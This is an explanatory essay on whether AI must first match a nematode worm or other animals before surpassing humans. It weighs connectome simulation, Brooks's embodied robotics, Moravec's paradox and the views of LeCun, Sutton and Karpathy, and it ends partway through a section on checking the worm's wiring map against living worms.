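# Must AI match a worm or a fly before it can surpass humans?

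## What the claim says and what "matching an animal" can mean

People in and around artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether machines must match some simpler animal before they can match or surpass humans. The view that they must is the prerequisite claim. A biological benchmark is an ability, structure or quantity found in a living animal and used as a standard for machines. The most popular one is the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm, or nematode, about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Biologists published a first map of the connections between these neurons in 1986, but simulations of the whole system have only recently begun to work, imperfectly and for a limited range of behaviours, according to *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025). Supporters of the prerequisite claim argue that if nobody can reproduce 302 neurons, it is premature to talk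 of machines beyond the human level.

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals, combines them and passes a signal on. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron affects another, and a connectome is a map of the neurons and synapses in a nervous system. An artificial neural network is a program in which many simple units add up weighted numbers and pass the result to other units. It follows the same outline as a nervous system but leaves out nearly all the biology, and building and training one doesn't require copying any particular brain. Training means adjusting the weights, in many small automatic steps, until the output improves on some measure. In reinforcement learning, the program tries actions, and those that lead to reward become more likely. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually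 train further to follow instructions and solve problems.

### From simulating brains to building AI

Tom Hartsfield wrote an early version of the worm argument for RealClearScience, and Big Think also ran it as *Attention Ray Kurzweil*. Kurzweil is a futurist known for predicting a "singularity", after which machines surpass people and people might copy their minds onto computers. Hartsfield compared the worm's 302 neurons and 5,000 to 7,000 synapses with the human brain's 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. He wrote that a computer with a billion transistors could make only a weak and incorrect guess at what the worm would do. He concluded that a comprehensive simulation of a human brain was not feasible in the near future, so mind uploading would have to wait.

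That conclusion follows fairly well, because someone who cannot copy a small nervous system is poorly placed to copy a large one. But when the blog Integral Options reposted the article as *Attention Ray Kurzweil* (2013), the blogger presented it as a blow to Kurzweil's project of building a human-like artificial intelligence. This different conclusion requires a premise that Hartsfield never argued for, that human-like AI has to come from copying the brain. Assuming this is forgivable when discussing Kurzweil, who, as the blogger noted, based his forecast partly on how well scientists understand the brain, but much less so in a general argument about machines.

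Other writers have drawn different conclusions from the same animal. Indiana Public Media's *C. elegans Casts Doubt On Kurzweil's Impending Singularity* (2019), like Hartsfield, questioned the digital copying of a human brain. In a review quoted in Vice's *Here's Your Ray Kurzweil Grain of Salt*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued that computational neuroscience could not yet understand the roundworm, so Kurzweil was not justified in promising to explain the human brain soon. The writer Claire Evans extended the comparison to AI in *Enter the Meadow*. She told her readers that they need not worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI) while "Artificial Worm Intelligence" remained so remote, and mentioned that simulating one second of a worm crawling took ten hours of computing. In June 2025, HOLO's *Claire L. Evans Is Not Losing Any Sleep over AGI* reprinted the remark.

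These arguments blur a distinction made in a debate about GPT-3, an early LLM, on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. The distinction separates the cognitive science question of whether people think the way a model does from the engineering question of whether enlarging such models is the way to better AI. The answers are related, since a system that lacks some human ability may lack a mechanism that people have, but an artificial system can equal or exceed a natural one while working differently.

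### Three ways to match a worm

"Matching" an animal can mean at least three things. A structural match is a simulation that reproduces the animal's nervous system closely enough to generate its behaviour. Whole-brain emulation is the ambitious form, meant to reproduce a particular brain's activity from its measured structure and function. A behavioural match is a machine that does what the animal does, by whatever means. A computing-power match is hardware or a model whose computation equals the amount estimated for the animal's brain. Any one of these can occur without the other two, as the worm's way of finding food by smell shows.

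*A multi-animal tracker for studying complex behaviors* describes the two main rules by which worms follow a chemical trail. A worm turns more often when the concentration is falling and less often when it is rising, so it gradually drifts towards higher concentrations. Biologists call this a biased random walk. A worm crawling across the gradient also bends its path towards the side with the higher concentration, which is called weathervaning.

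An engineer could give both rules to a small wheeled robot with a chemical sensor, a memory of the last few readings and a few lines of code. The robot would reach the food without simulating any neurons or needing a powerful processor. Single cells, which have no neurons, also climb chemical gradients by a biased random walk, as *Concerted pulsatile and graded neural dynamics enables efficient chemotaxis in C. elegans* notes.

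Whether the robot matches the worm's behaviour depends on how closely one looks. *Neural sequences underlying directed turning in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports recordings of worms heading for butanone, an odour they like, and away from octanol, one they avoid. The worms also steer the angle of their turns to improve their bearing, which the robot does not do. The robot only finds food, whereas worms also sleep, remember what made them sick, and stack themselves into towers to hitch a ride on bees, according to a worm researcher who writes as ccli in *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*. This wider repertoire gave force to the claim in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018) that simple organisms show complex behaviour that is still difficult for AI systems. Matching all of these behaviours in one body is much harder than matching one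 of them.

Suppose instead that someone has a simulation of all 302 of a worm's neurons that sends the right commands to the muscles whenever it receives the signals a smell would cause. This is a structural match. It can't find food because it has no sensor or body, though its output would steer a real worm correctly. It may also run more slowly than the living animal. According to *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, a supercomputer simulation of a network on the scale of the human cerebellum, with about 68 billion neurons, ran 600 times slower than the activity it modelled. At that rate, simulating one second of a worm's crawling would take ten minutes.

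*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) lists as an open question what level of anatomical, molecular and physiological detail would be enough to reproduce the worm's behaviour. Correct behaviour also doesn't prove that the structure behind it is correct. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes an early model worm that responded to a poke as a real one would, because its makers had used machine learning to find neuron values that produced this response. Some models match the worm only in part. The one in *Neural model generating klinotaxis behavior accompanied by a random walk* starts from the connectome and reaches the peak of a simulated salt gradient, but this is only one of the worm's many behaviours.

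Computing power is the easiest thing to match, although estimates of how much is needed vary widely. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) puts the human brain at 10^16 computations per second, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put it at 10^20 to 10^21. Dividing these figures by Hartsfield's 100 trillion synapses gives between 100 and 10 million operations per synapse per second. On the crude assumption that each of the worm's 7,000 synapses needs the same number, the whole animal needs between 700,000 and 70 billion operations per second. An ordinary graphics card performs trillions. So on either estimate, existing hardware already matches the worm in computing power, though hardware alone can't do what the worm does, such as find food. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also place the worm within reach of present hardware.

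People who defend the prerequisite claim rarely say which kind of match they mean. AI has already matched the worm in computing power but not in structure. Whether it has matched the worm's behaviour depends on how much of the worm's life the comparison includes.

### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest version of the claim, strict necessity, is that no machine can surpass people until some machine has matched the animal. One counterexample is enough to refute it. For narrow tasks, meaning bounded tasks with a clear measure of success, such as a board game or a contest, the psychologist Steven Pinker gives one in an exchange in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Since the 1970s, a few lines of code have been able to recall strings of digits far better than any human. That was possible before the worm's wiring was mapped.

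Pinker added that such feats do nothing to drive a car or cure cancer, so his example covers only narrow tasks. General intelligence is the ability to learn and act well across the wide range of tasks and settings that people handle. William Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) describes AGI as a single system that does most or all of the narrow tasks in a coordinated fashion. A program that recalls digits refutes strict necessity for narrow tasks but not for general intelligence. To refute it there, someone would have to build a generally intelligent machine while the worm was still unmatched. Aaronson replied to Pinker that people can regard their devices as mere tools only while plenty of tasks remain that people can do and the devices cannot. That is fair, but many wins by separate machines would still not be the single system that Rapaport describes.

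Whether AI must match a worm first can also depend on how intelligence is defined. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, object to defining it as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, since a nematode that manages to reproduce in a compost heap would qualify. They instead make the use of language a necessary condition of AGI. If the worm counts as modestly intelligent, as it does under the broader definition, failing to match it looks bad for AI. But the worm does not meet the language criterion at all, so it is hard to see why a machine judged by that criterion should have to match a worm first.

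Landgrebe and Smith, in a later book that Rapaport reviews, supply the premise that the worm argument usually leaves out. They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, and that no mathematics can model so complex a system well enough. If the "only way" premise were true, the worm would be a reasonable test of progress. Rapaport replies by distinguishing emulation from simulation. In his usage, to emulate a system is to do what it does in the same way, perhaps down to the same algorithm, while to simulate it is to get the same results by any method. An AGI only has to come within the range of human ability, so simulation is enough. He also objects that even if no known mathematics can model the system, it does not follow that no mathematics could. He allows that neural structure may turn out to be essential to human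 thought, but says that this needs an argument.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He raised this as an objection to his own test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, because a machine might think and still fail. He added that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine passed. His suggestion shows why a machine's unlikeness to living things, by itself, counts for little against it, though it is not evidence that such thinking machines are possible.

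The more modest claim of practical necessity is that other routes may exist in principle, but none is feasible with the time, money and knowledge that people have. A reader called Gadi argued for something close to this in a comment on Aaronson's *AlphaCode as a dog speaking mediocre English*. He wrote that nervous systems competed for hundreds of millions of years before evolution produced humans, and that nobody should assume a shortcut past all that computation. He bet that the first general intelligence would come from simulating a human brain, which takes advantage of work that nature has already done. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have defended a different practical case, for building animal-level machines first. A counterexample on a narrow task does little to weaken the claim of practical necessity. An affordable, working route to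 general intelligence without first matching an animal would refute it, and steady progress along such a route would weaken it well before then.

*Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* disputes the practical claim. Its author doubts that scientists will fully explain even the simplest worm nervous system at the cellular level in the foreseeable future. But an engineer who borrows the brain's high-level algorithms can skip those details, so AGI could arrive before anyone fully understands the worm. The weak point of this reply is that engineers may not be able to identify the right algorithms without the details.

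The most defensible version of the claim is that the long failure to match a worm is evidence that AGI is far off, even if nobody has to match the worm first. Because this is a claim about probabilities, no single counterexample refutes it. Learning of the failure should multiply the odds that AGI is distant by the probability of the failure if AGI were distant, divided by its probability if AGI were near. Suppose the odds start even and the probabilities are invented for illustration. If progress on the two problems tends to go together, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.3, and the odds rise to 3 to 1. If the problems have little in common, they might be 0.9 and 0.8, and the odds rise only to about 1.1 to 1. Rebutting the claim therefore requires showing that the worm is hard for reasons that don't apply to AGI.

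*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that a concentrated, steadily funded effort could probably answer many of the open questions about the worm, so the failure to reproduce it may be partly due to a shortage of organised work. But the researcher who writes as ccli thinks people have tried pretty hard, and she is baffled that chatbots are already useful while nobody can build an algorithm that works like a worm. This could mean that AI is missing something basic, or that building a useful chatbot and reproducing a worm are not very closely related problems.

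Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put numbers on the evidential version of the claim. They take the worm as evidence that important algorithms are still missing, while granting that AGI need not come from brain simulation. They also set a high standard, "transformative" AGI, which could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They gave the necessary algorithms a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2043, and multiplied this by their estimates for the other steps to reach 0.4 per cent overall. If the algorithms were certain and the other estimates stayed the same, the total would rise only to about 0.7 per cent. Most of their pessimism comes from the price of computing, the supply of chips, the state of robotics and the chance of war.

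## The proposal to build animal-level machines first

The practical case for starting with animals comes mainly from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He wrote *Intelligence without representation* in 1987, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 1991. Most AI researchers at the time worked on reasoning, planning or language, usually with programs that manipulated symbols standing for things in the world. Brooks thought this was the wrong place to start. He wanted engineers to build complete, simple creatures that could cope on their own in an ordinary building, then add abilities step by step until they reached human intelligence.

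### Brooks's argument from evolution

Brooks began with a timeline of evolution. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and other vertebrates 550 million years ago, insects 450 million, mammals 250 million and primates 120 million. The immediate predecessors of the great apes appeared 18 million years ago, and humans took roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Palaeontologists would revise several of these dates, but his argument depends only on their rough proportions.

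Brooks took the proportions as a guide to difficulty. Evolution needed a very long time to produce creatures that could move around a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce, so he reasoned that this must be the hard part of intelligence. Language, expert knowledge and reasoning appeared very late, so he thought they must be fairly simple for a creature that can already move and sense. He concluded that mobility, sharp vision and survival skills are a necessary basis for true intelligence, and that engineers should therefore build them first.

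Brooks also had an argument that does not depend on the timetable. A programmer who wants a program to reason about chairs might tell it only that people can sit on them. But a chair in a real room may stand at an odd angle with a coat over it, and much of the work is recognising it as something to sit on. Brooks complained that researchers did this abstraction themselves and left their programs little to do except search through the possibilities. He insisted on real sensors and real movement at every stage because he thought researchers could too easily fool themselves in a simplified world.

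His robots had a layered design he called the subsumption architecture. In the first robot, the bottom layer used sonar to avoid hitting things. The second layer made the robot wander by choosing a new heading about every ten seconds, and the third picked out distant places and steered towards them. Each layer ran from sensors to motors, so the lower layers kept working while engineers added more. Higher layers could override lower ones, and the robot had no central model of the room. These machines moved around busy offices without supervision, which was impressive for the 1980s.

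Brooks admitted that he did not know how many layers engineers could stack before the interactions between them became unmanageable, or how complex the behaviour could get without a central model. In 1993 his group moved from insect-like robots to a humanoid one, Cog, without first testing these limits on robots of intermediate complexity.

The best-known part of the paper is a story set in the 1890s, when artificial flight is the fashionable problem. A time machine takes some of the engineers working on it to the 1980s, where they spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. They return convinced that flight is possible and start copying the seats and double-glazed windows and trying to understand the plastics. A few connectionists (people who work on neural networks) among them have glimpsed an engine with its cover off and are preoccupied with it.

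The seats stand for reasoning and language, which people notice in themselves, while the machinery that keeps the plane up stands for moving and sensing. The story is a good warning against copying superficial features, but it doesn't show which parts of human intelligence are superficial. Someone who believes that intelligence comes mainly from learning from huge amounts of data could tell the same story against Brooks, with legs and sonar as the seats. The connectionists he was teasing belong to the line of research that later produced LLMs.

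### What the length of evolution measures

By Brooks's dates, about 84 per cent of the history of life had passed before the first vertebrates appeared. Much of that time went into the evolution of cell chemistry and photosynthesis, which no one plans to reproduce in AI. Brooks could reply that single cells also sense and move, or he could count from the first vertebrates, in which case more than 99 per cent of the time still came before humans. His proportions therefore hold up reasonably well, but it is much less clear that they measure difficulty.

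If reasoning is simple for a creature that can already move and sense, it is odd that so few lineages have acquired it. Insects have had 450 million years to do so. A defender of Brooks would probably answer that insects had no use for it, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and beetles do well without abstract reasoning. That seems right, but it implies that the time an ability took to appear depends on how much it benefited the animal as well as on how hard it was to evolve. Human reasoning may have evolved quickly because it was unusually useful.

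How long an ability took to evolve is at best a rough guide to how hard it will be to engineer, partly because engineers work differently from natural selection. Natural selection makes small changes to existing bodies, and each change has to leave an animal that can survive. An engineer can start from scratch, borrow a part from another machine or write down a procedure that people already know. Long multiplication appeared extremely late in the history of life, but it was among the first things computers did.

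An ability that evolved earlier isn't necessarily a prerequisite for one that evolved later. Human ancestors had hair before they had language, for example, but language doesn't depend on hair. Brooks therefore needs a reason why the later ability relies on the earlier one. His criticism of abstraction offers a possible reason: if a system has never sensed a chair, its symbol for a chair may not refer to anything. That could be true even if the evolutionary timetable proves nothing, and it is the part of his argument that bears most directly on whether AI must match animals first.

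### Robots or software

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, replied to Brooks in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993). He was willing to suppose that AI researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but he argued that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient for this, since operating systems and databases are real environments too. His group was building a "softbot", or software robot, for UNIX. Such a program might not have a file's location, so it has to search one directory, revise its plan and search another. This work led the group to study how to plan with incomplete information and how to combine planning with action.

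One of his arguments was that experiments in software need less money, effort and expertise than experiments with robots. He also thought that Brooks's robots drew AI researchers towards the mechanics of perception and movement, which could distract them from the field's main questions. Brooks, however, considered perception and movement to be the core of the field.

Brooks had already published his best answer in *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), which named situatedness and embodiment as the two cornerstones of his approach. A situated system deals directly with the world as it is at that moment, rather than working from a description. A softbot could be situated, so the dispute is about whether a system needs a body. Brooks argued that only a system with a body is proven to cope with the real world, and that only physical contact gives a system's symbols meaning.

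His point about proof is strong. People designed operating systems for programs to use, so files have names and commands do much the same thing each time. A softbot therefore gets its abstractions ready-made, which is what Brooks had complained about. Success there would not show that the program could manage a kitchen, and general intelligence covers the settings that people handle, including kitchens. But this argument is about when to declare success, and it doesn't show that engineers have to build the body first.

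Later work on software agents suggested a different order. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, described one attempt in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His project at OpenAI tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An untrained agent that clicks at random almost never earns a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now train such agents on top of an LLM, and Karpathy concluded that the language model has to come first because it supplies the internal representations the agent needs. Brooks would have expected language to come after action. A web page is much simpler than an office, so the result does not settle what a robot needs, but it came from a failed attempt to build something, which is better evidence about engineering than the fossil record.

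### Moravec's paradox

Brooks cited the roboticist Hans Moravec in support of his view. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was also evolutionary. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, so people don't notice the enormous amount of work their brains do to see and move. Abstract thought is recent, people are not especially good at it, and they can often write down its steps.

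*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) quotes Moravec's description of abstract thought as "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". In the same passage, Moravec holds that the trick works only because much older knowledge of how to sense and move supports it. This claim goes beyond Moravec's paradox, which concerns what is hard for machines. One can accept the paradox without accepting that abstract thought depends on this older knowledge.

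The difference matters because a harder ability need not come first. A student who finds Greek harder than arithmetic will probably learn arithmetic first. If perception and movement are harder for machines than abstract reasoning, we should expect machines to reason well before they move well, and this is roughly what happened with games. Zador and colleagues point out that AI easily beats any human at chess, yet in 2022 nobody had built an effective machine that could walk to a shelf, take down the chess set, lay out the pieces and play. They offer this as a reason to work on animal abilities, but it is also an example of a machine surpassing people at a narrow task without those abilities.

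Whether the paradox still holds depends partly on how it is measured, which this report discusses later when it compares machines with animals on the animals' own tasks. But people still find versions of it. In September 2025 Patel interviewed Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and published the conversation as *Richard Sutton*. Patel remarked that mammals keep learning throughout their lives, unlike AI systems, but that AI systems can solve difficult mathematical problems that almost no animal can. Sutton named Moravec's paradox in reply. This extends the paradox beyond seeing and moving to learning, where a gap might weaken a claim of general intelligence more.

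### The animal-first view since 2022

Zador and colleagues, a group of 27 neuroscientists and AI researchers that included Yann LeCun, turned Brooks's idea into a proposed research programme that ends with an embodied Turing test. A model animal passes if observers cannot distinguish its behaviour from that of the living animal. The test differs by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. They judged that no AI system was close to passing.

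They propose a series of tests that starts with worms and flies, then moves to fish, rodents and primates, with each stage building on the last. Biologists already have large datasets on these animals' behavior, brain activity, muscles and skeletons. Researchers could use this data to train the artificial animals and to score them. Much of this work can be done in simulation, which is a partial concession to Etzioni, although the simulated animal still has a body and must obey the physics of its world.

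They write that matching the perceptual and motor abilities of animals would be most of the work towards general AI, leaving a considerably smaller step to the human level. They also write that adapting a model of one species to others, even humans, may be straightforward. These claims rely on the same evolutionary reasoning as Brooks's and have the same problem. Their evidence from machines is more useful. A program that beats people at the video game *Breakout* can fail badly after a slight change to the rules or to a few pixels, because it has learned to turn pixels into actions without understanding the objects in the game. Animals have to deal with new situations all the time, which is a good reason to study how they do it, though it doesn't rule out other ways of becoming flexible.

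Efficiency is another of their reasons. They say that training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours and that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. At that rate, a brain would take over 5,000 years to use as much energy. Engineers may well be able to learn from animals how to make machines more efficient, but a machine can be intelligent without being efficient.

The test is stricter than its purpose requires because a machine can fail it, as it can fail Turing's own test, just by being different. An artificial beaver that built better dams than real beavers, but by a method no beaver uses, would fail, even though the difference in method would be a poor reason to rate its general intelligence lower.

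LeCun has put the prerequisite claim more bluntly than his co-authors. In February 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he wrote on social media that AI was nowhere near the level of cats and dogs, which it would have to reach before human level. He thought a house cat had far more common sense and understanding of the world than any LLM. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, betting that LLMs are the wrong route to human-level AI. The company works on world models, which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next. A system can use these predictions to plan by comparing the likely results of its actions.

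It is not obvious what "cat-level" means for a system that can write a proof but cannot jump onto a bookcase. If human-level AI has to do everything people do, it has to see, move and handle objects at least roughly as well as a cat. LeCun is then right almost by definition that it needs these abilities, though they could come last. The more interesting claim is that a machine without a cat's grasp of the physical world cannot reason well in general, and for that he needs evidence that LLMs fail at reasoning because they lack it. Zador and colleagues argued something similar in 2022, attributing LLMs' trouble with causal reasoning and physical common sense to a lack of real-world experience. LLMs have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Patel pointed out to Sutton. Sutton answered that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas a learner has to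 find out about the physical world by experience. That is a fair reply, but it concedes that a machine may be able to do quite a lot of reasoning without such experience.

Sutton made a remark about animals that is easily confused with LeCun's. He told Patel, "If we understood a squirrel, I think we'd be almost all the way there", meaning all the way to understanding human intelligence. He called language a small veneer on the surface. In his view, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and an intelligent system learns by acting and seeing what happens. Squirrels, he noted, don't go to school. He objects that an LLM learns what people would say, has no goal in the world and does not change when something unexpected happens.

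Patel countered that no animal can make semiconductors or go to the moon, so anyone who wants to replicate intelligence ought to study what makes humans special. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that no one could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely, so each generation has to start by imitating its elders. Sutton agreed with this account but thought imitation was a small addition to trial-and-error learning. The addition may be small in the sense that a squirrel's brain already contains most of the machinery, but it has an enormous effect on what people can do, which is usually what people have in mind when they ask whether machines will surpass humans.

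Sutton also concedes that starting with human knowledge and then letting a system learn from experience is not bad in principle. He says it has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers get locked into the knowledge they put in and lose to people whose methods scale better. His view is therefore a forecast about research, which is a much weaker claim than that machines must match a squirrel first.

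The most recent statement comes from an August 2025 workshop. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though not necessarily sufficient, for generally intelligent agents. They argue that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that complex behaviour is evolutionarily continuous from octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees to humans. But all the agreed examples are also alive, made of cells and descended from a common ancestor, so they can't show which of their shared features intelligence needs.

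Their definition of an embodied system is broad enough to include simulated systems, provided that they sense and act on their surroundings, have a body with physical limits and keep an identity over time. They also allow that LLMs may already show "simulated" general intelligence and suggest that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind. If an LLM without a body did everything that the definition of general intelligence requires, it is hard to know what further failure would show that its intelligence was merely simulated. The hypothesis would be easier to test if the LLM fell short on some class of tasks.

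| Who | What they call for | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Mobility, sharp vision and survival skills, in real robots | A necessary basis for true intelligence |
| Zador and colleagues | The sensorimotor abilities that animals share, in robots or simulations | Most of the work towards general AI |
| LeCun | Cat-level and dog-level AI | A stage that must come before human-level AI |
| Sutton, interviewed by Patel | Understanding how humans are animals, especially how they learn from experience | Understanding human intelligence |
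| Fellous and colleagues | A body, real or simulated | A necessary condition of general intelligence, as a hypothesis |

None of these people asks for a machine that matches an animal's structure. Even Zador and colleagues, who put worms at the start of their series, want a machine that behaves like a worm and would use the biology as a guide. These proposals give little support to the claim that AI must first reproduce the worm's 302 neurons.

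### Karpathy's ghosts

Karpathy answered Sutton in a blog post, *Animals vs Ghosts*, on 1 October 2025, and discussed the subject again with Patel later that month. He said that AI developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, by which he meant wholly digital things made by imitating what people have put on the internet. He is wary of taking animals as a model because evolution made them by a process that developers are not running, and he has no idea how they would run it.

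Karpathy gave the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of being born. It has had no time to learn this by trial and error, so evolution must have built in most of the skill. Karpathy thinks that much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing, and that people use reinforcement learning mainly for physical skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems. If so, Sutton's squirrel is a poor model for a machine that starts with nothing. Developers give their machines a head start by pre-training them on text, which Karpathy calls "crappy evolution".

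Patel was not sure that evolution and pre-training give the same kind of head start. He put human DNA at three gigabytes, or about one bit for every 4,000 of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, which is far too little to specify every connection. So evolution seems to provide a way of learning, whereas pre-training provides knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed, but replied that pre-training provides both, since a network that learns to continue text also develops general procedures for picking up patterns. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures. He also suspects that the knowledge holds models back when they meet something unlike anything on the internet, which Sutton could fairly cite in support of his own view.

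Building an animal-level machine first would also mean giving up the head start that human text provides. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, a reply to Sutton, Trask estimates that evolution may have used more than 10^50 operations to arrive at human abilities, against about 10^26 for a current AI model, and argues that training on human text lets a model inherit the results. The figure for evolution is Trask's own and very rough. It also counts against Sutton only if engineers would have to find the design of a good learner by blind search, and Sutton expects them to work it out. Still, Trask gives an answer to the commenter Gadi, who thought that all this past computation left brain simulation as the only practical shortcut. Training on text is another shortcut, and it takes much less computation than simulating a brain.

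In *The space of minds*, Karpathy describes animal intelligence as a single point in a large space of possible intelligences. He argues that it is so general because an animal has to handle many different tasks among rivals and predators, and failing at any of them can kill it. An LLM is under pressure to imitate text, earn rewards on training problems and please its users. It can survive failing to count the letters in a word, so its abilities are more uneven. This is probably a better argument for Brooks's side than the one from evolutionary time, because it identifies something that animals went through and LLMs did not. But it supports using a wider range of tasks, with harsher penalties for failure, which developers could try to provide without building an artificial animal.

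In the blog post, Karpathy thinks developers may be able to make their ghosts more like animals over time, and he told Patel that they should. He thinks it equally possible that the two will drift further apart, and that ghosts will be to animals what planes are to birds, permanently different but still able to change the world. Changing the world requires less than general intelligence, since a very useful machine might do it and still lack abilities that every mammal has.

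Progress on continual learning could most easily show whether Sutton or Karpathy is wrong. Karpathy includes it among the difficult but tractable problems that he expects to take about a decade. If developers add it to LLMs, Sutton will have been wrong to call these models the wrong place to start. He will have been right about the route if LLMs stall without it and a system that learns from its own experience overtakes them, but that could happen without anyone first building a machine with the abilities of a squirrel.

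## The nematode: a complete wiring map without a working copy

Unlike the animal-first researchers, people who cite *C. elegans* as evidence against AI usually take matching the worm to mean copying the structure of its nervous system. Biologists have had a map of that nervous system for forty years, but nobody has turned it into a simulation that does everything the worm does. The implications for AI depend on why nobody has succeeded.

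### Why biologists chose this worm

The biologist Sydney Brenner picked *C. elegans* in 1965 because it seemed relatively easy to figure out, according to ccli. The worm is cheap to keep and breeds in large numbers. Each of its 302 neurons has a name, and a biologist can find the same neuron in other worms, which is impossible in animals with bigger brains. Laboratories can therefore combine measurements from many worms.

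To make the map, John White and others in Brenner's group photographed thin slices of worm with an electron microscope and followed each neuron from slice to slice. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, couldn't handle the task, so they traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. The work took 15 years, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The map they published in 1986 was pieced together from five animals, as Asterisk notes. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a major gap in that map, in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Later teams corrected the map and extended it to both sexes and several stages of growth, so the complete version dates from well after 1986.

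The worm's behaviour also looks manageable. Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023), in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, list what they consider the basic behaviours:

- moving forwards and backwards, changing speed, steering, turning and stopping
- feeding, by pumping bacteria through the throat
- laying eggs
- defecating
- the fixed movements of mating

They expect a good simulation to combine these into longer activities, such as finding a mate, fleeing a predator or avoiding a harmful chemical. They leave learning off the list because it takes too long for the experiments they propose. A simulation could therefore pass their test even if it couldn't learn, which real worms can do.

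### What the map leaves out

Haspel and colleagues quote the neuroscientists Eve Marder and Cornelia Bargmann, who wrote that nobody could work out the activity of even two neurons from their wiring without also knowing the properties of the neurons and their connections. A hypothetical circuit of three neurons shows why.

Suppose a sensory neuron S connects to a motor neuron M, which contracts a muscle. S also connects to an intermediate neuron I, and I connects to M. Numbers stand for how far a neuron's activity rises above its resting level or falls below it. A smell raises S by 1. The synapses from S to I and from S to M both excite, with a strength of 1, and the synapse from I to M has a strength of 2. M adds up what it receives from S directly and what it receives through I:

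- If I excites M, the change in M is 1 + (1 × 2) = +3, and the muscle contracts.
- If I inhibits M, the change in M is 1 − (1 × 2) = −1, and the muscle relaxes.

The same wiring map can produce opposite behaviors in the worm, depending on whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. If this sign is unknown for three synapses, the map allows eight different circuits, and if it is unknown for twenty, the map allows more than a million.

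Strength matters as well as sign. If I inhibits M with a strength of only 0.5, the change in M is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and the muscle contracts again. Anatomists can estimate a synapse's strength from its size and guess its sign from the genes active in the two neurons, but neither method is reliable. For example, a worm neuron called AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide, a small protein-like molecule.

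The map also doesn't show how quickly each neuron charges up, how long it stays active or how much input it needs. If neuron I reacts slowly, M rises by 1 when the smell arrives and drops to −1 only after the inhibition takes effect, so the muscle twitches before it relaxes. For decades the only way to measure these properties was to attach electrodes to individual cells, and Asterisk puts the practical limit at about three neurons at once.

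Neurons also communicate without synapses. A neuron can release a peptide that drifts through the surrounding fluid and acts on any cell with the right receptor. If S released a peptide that excited M, M would receive an input that the map doesn't show.

Finally, connections change with learning and with the animal's internal state. A chemical that weakened the inhibiting synapse from 2 to 0.5 would flip the circuit's output without changing its anatomy. Worms rely on something like this when they turn. Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* describes how tyramine, the worm's counterpart of noradrenaline, lets the nervous system move from one state to the next. Without it, a worm gets stuck in reverse or fails to make the turn it had planned.

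### Checking the map against living worms

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) went a long way towards showing how much these omissions matter. The researchers engineered worms whose neurons carried a light-sensitive protein and an indicator that glows when the neuron is active. They held each worm still, aimed a flash of half a second or less at one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded the other neurons in the head. With 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of the pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

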